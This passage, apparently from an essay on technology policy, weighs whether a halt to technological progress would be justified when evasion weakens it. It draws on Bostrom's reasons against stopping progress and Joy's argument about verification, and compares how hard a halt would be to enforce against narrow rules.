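Evasion would probably weaken a halt too. If evasion reduced the halt's effect in the same proportion, to about 0.033 points, the future would have to be worth 300,000 units to justify the halt. One of Bostrom's five reasons against stopping technological progress was that even a great effort would probably fail. A halt would also stop work on vaccines and other defences, and the 1-point figure leaves out the risk this would add. Weak enforcement of narrow rules therefore supports a halt only if a halt would be much easier to enforce. Joy's argument about verification gives some reason to think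 it might be, but inspectors would have many more laboratories to watch, and many more people would have a reason to hide their work.
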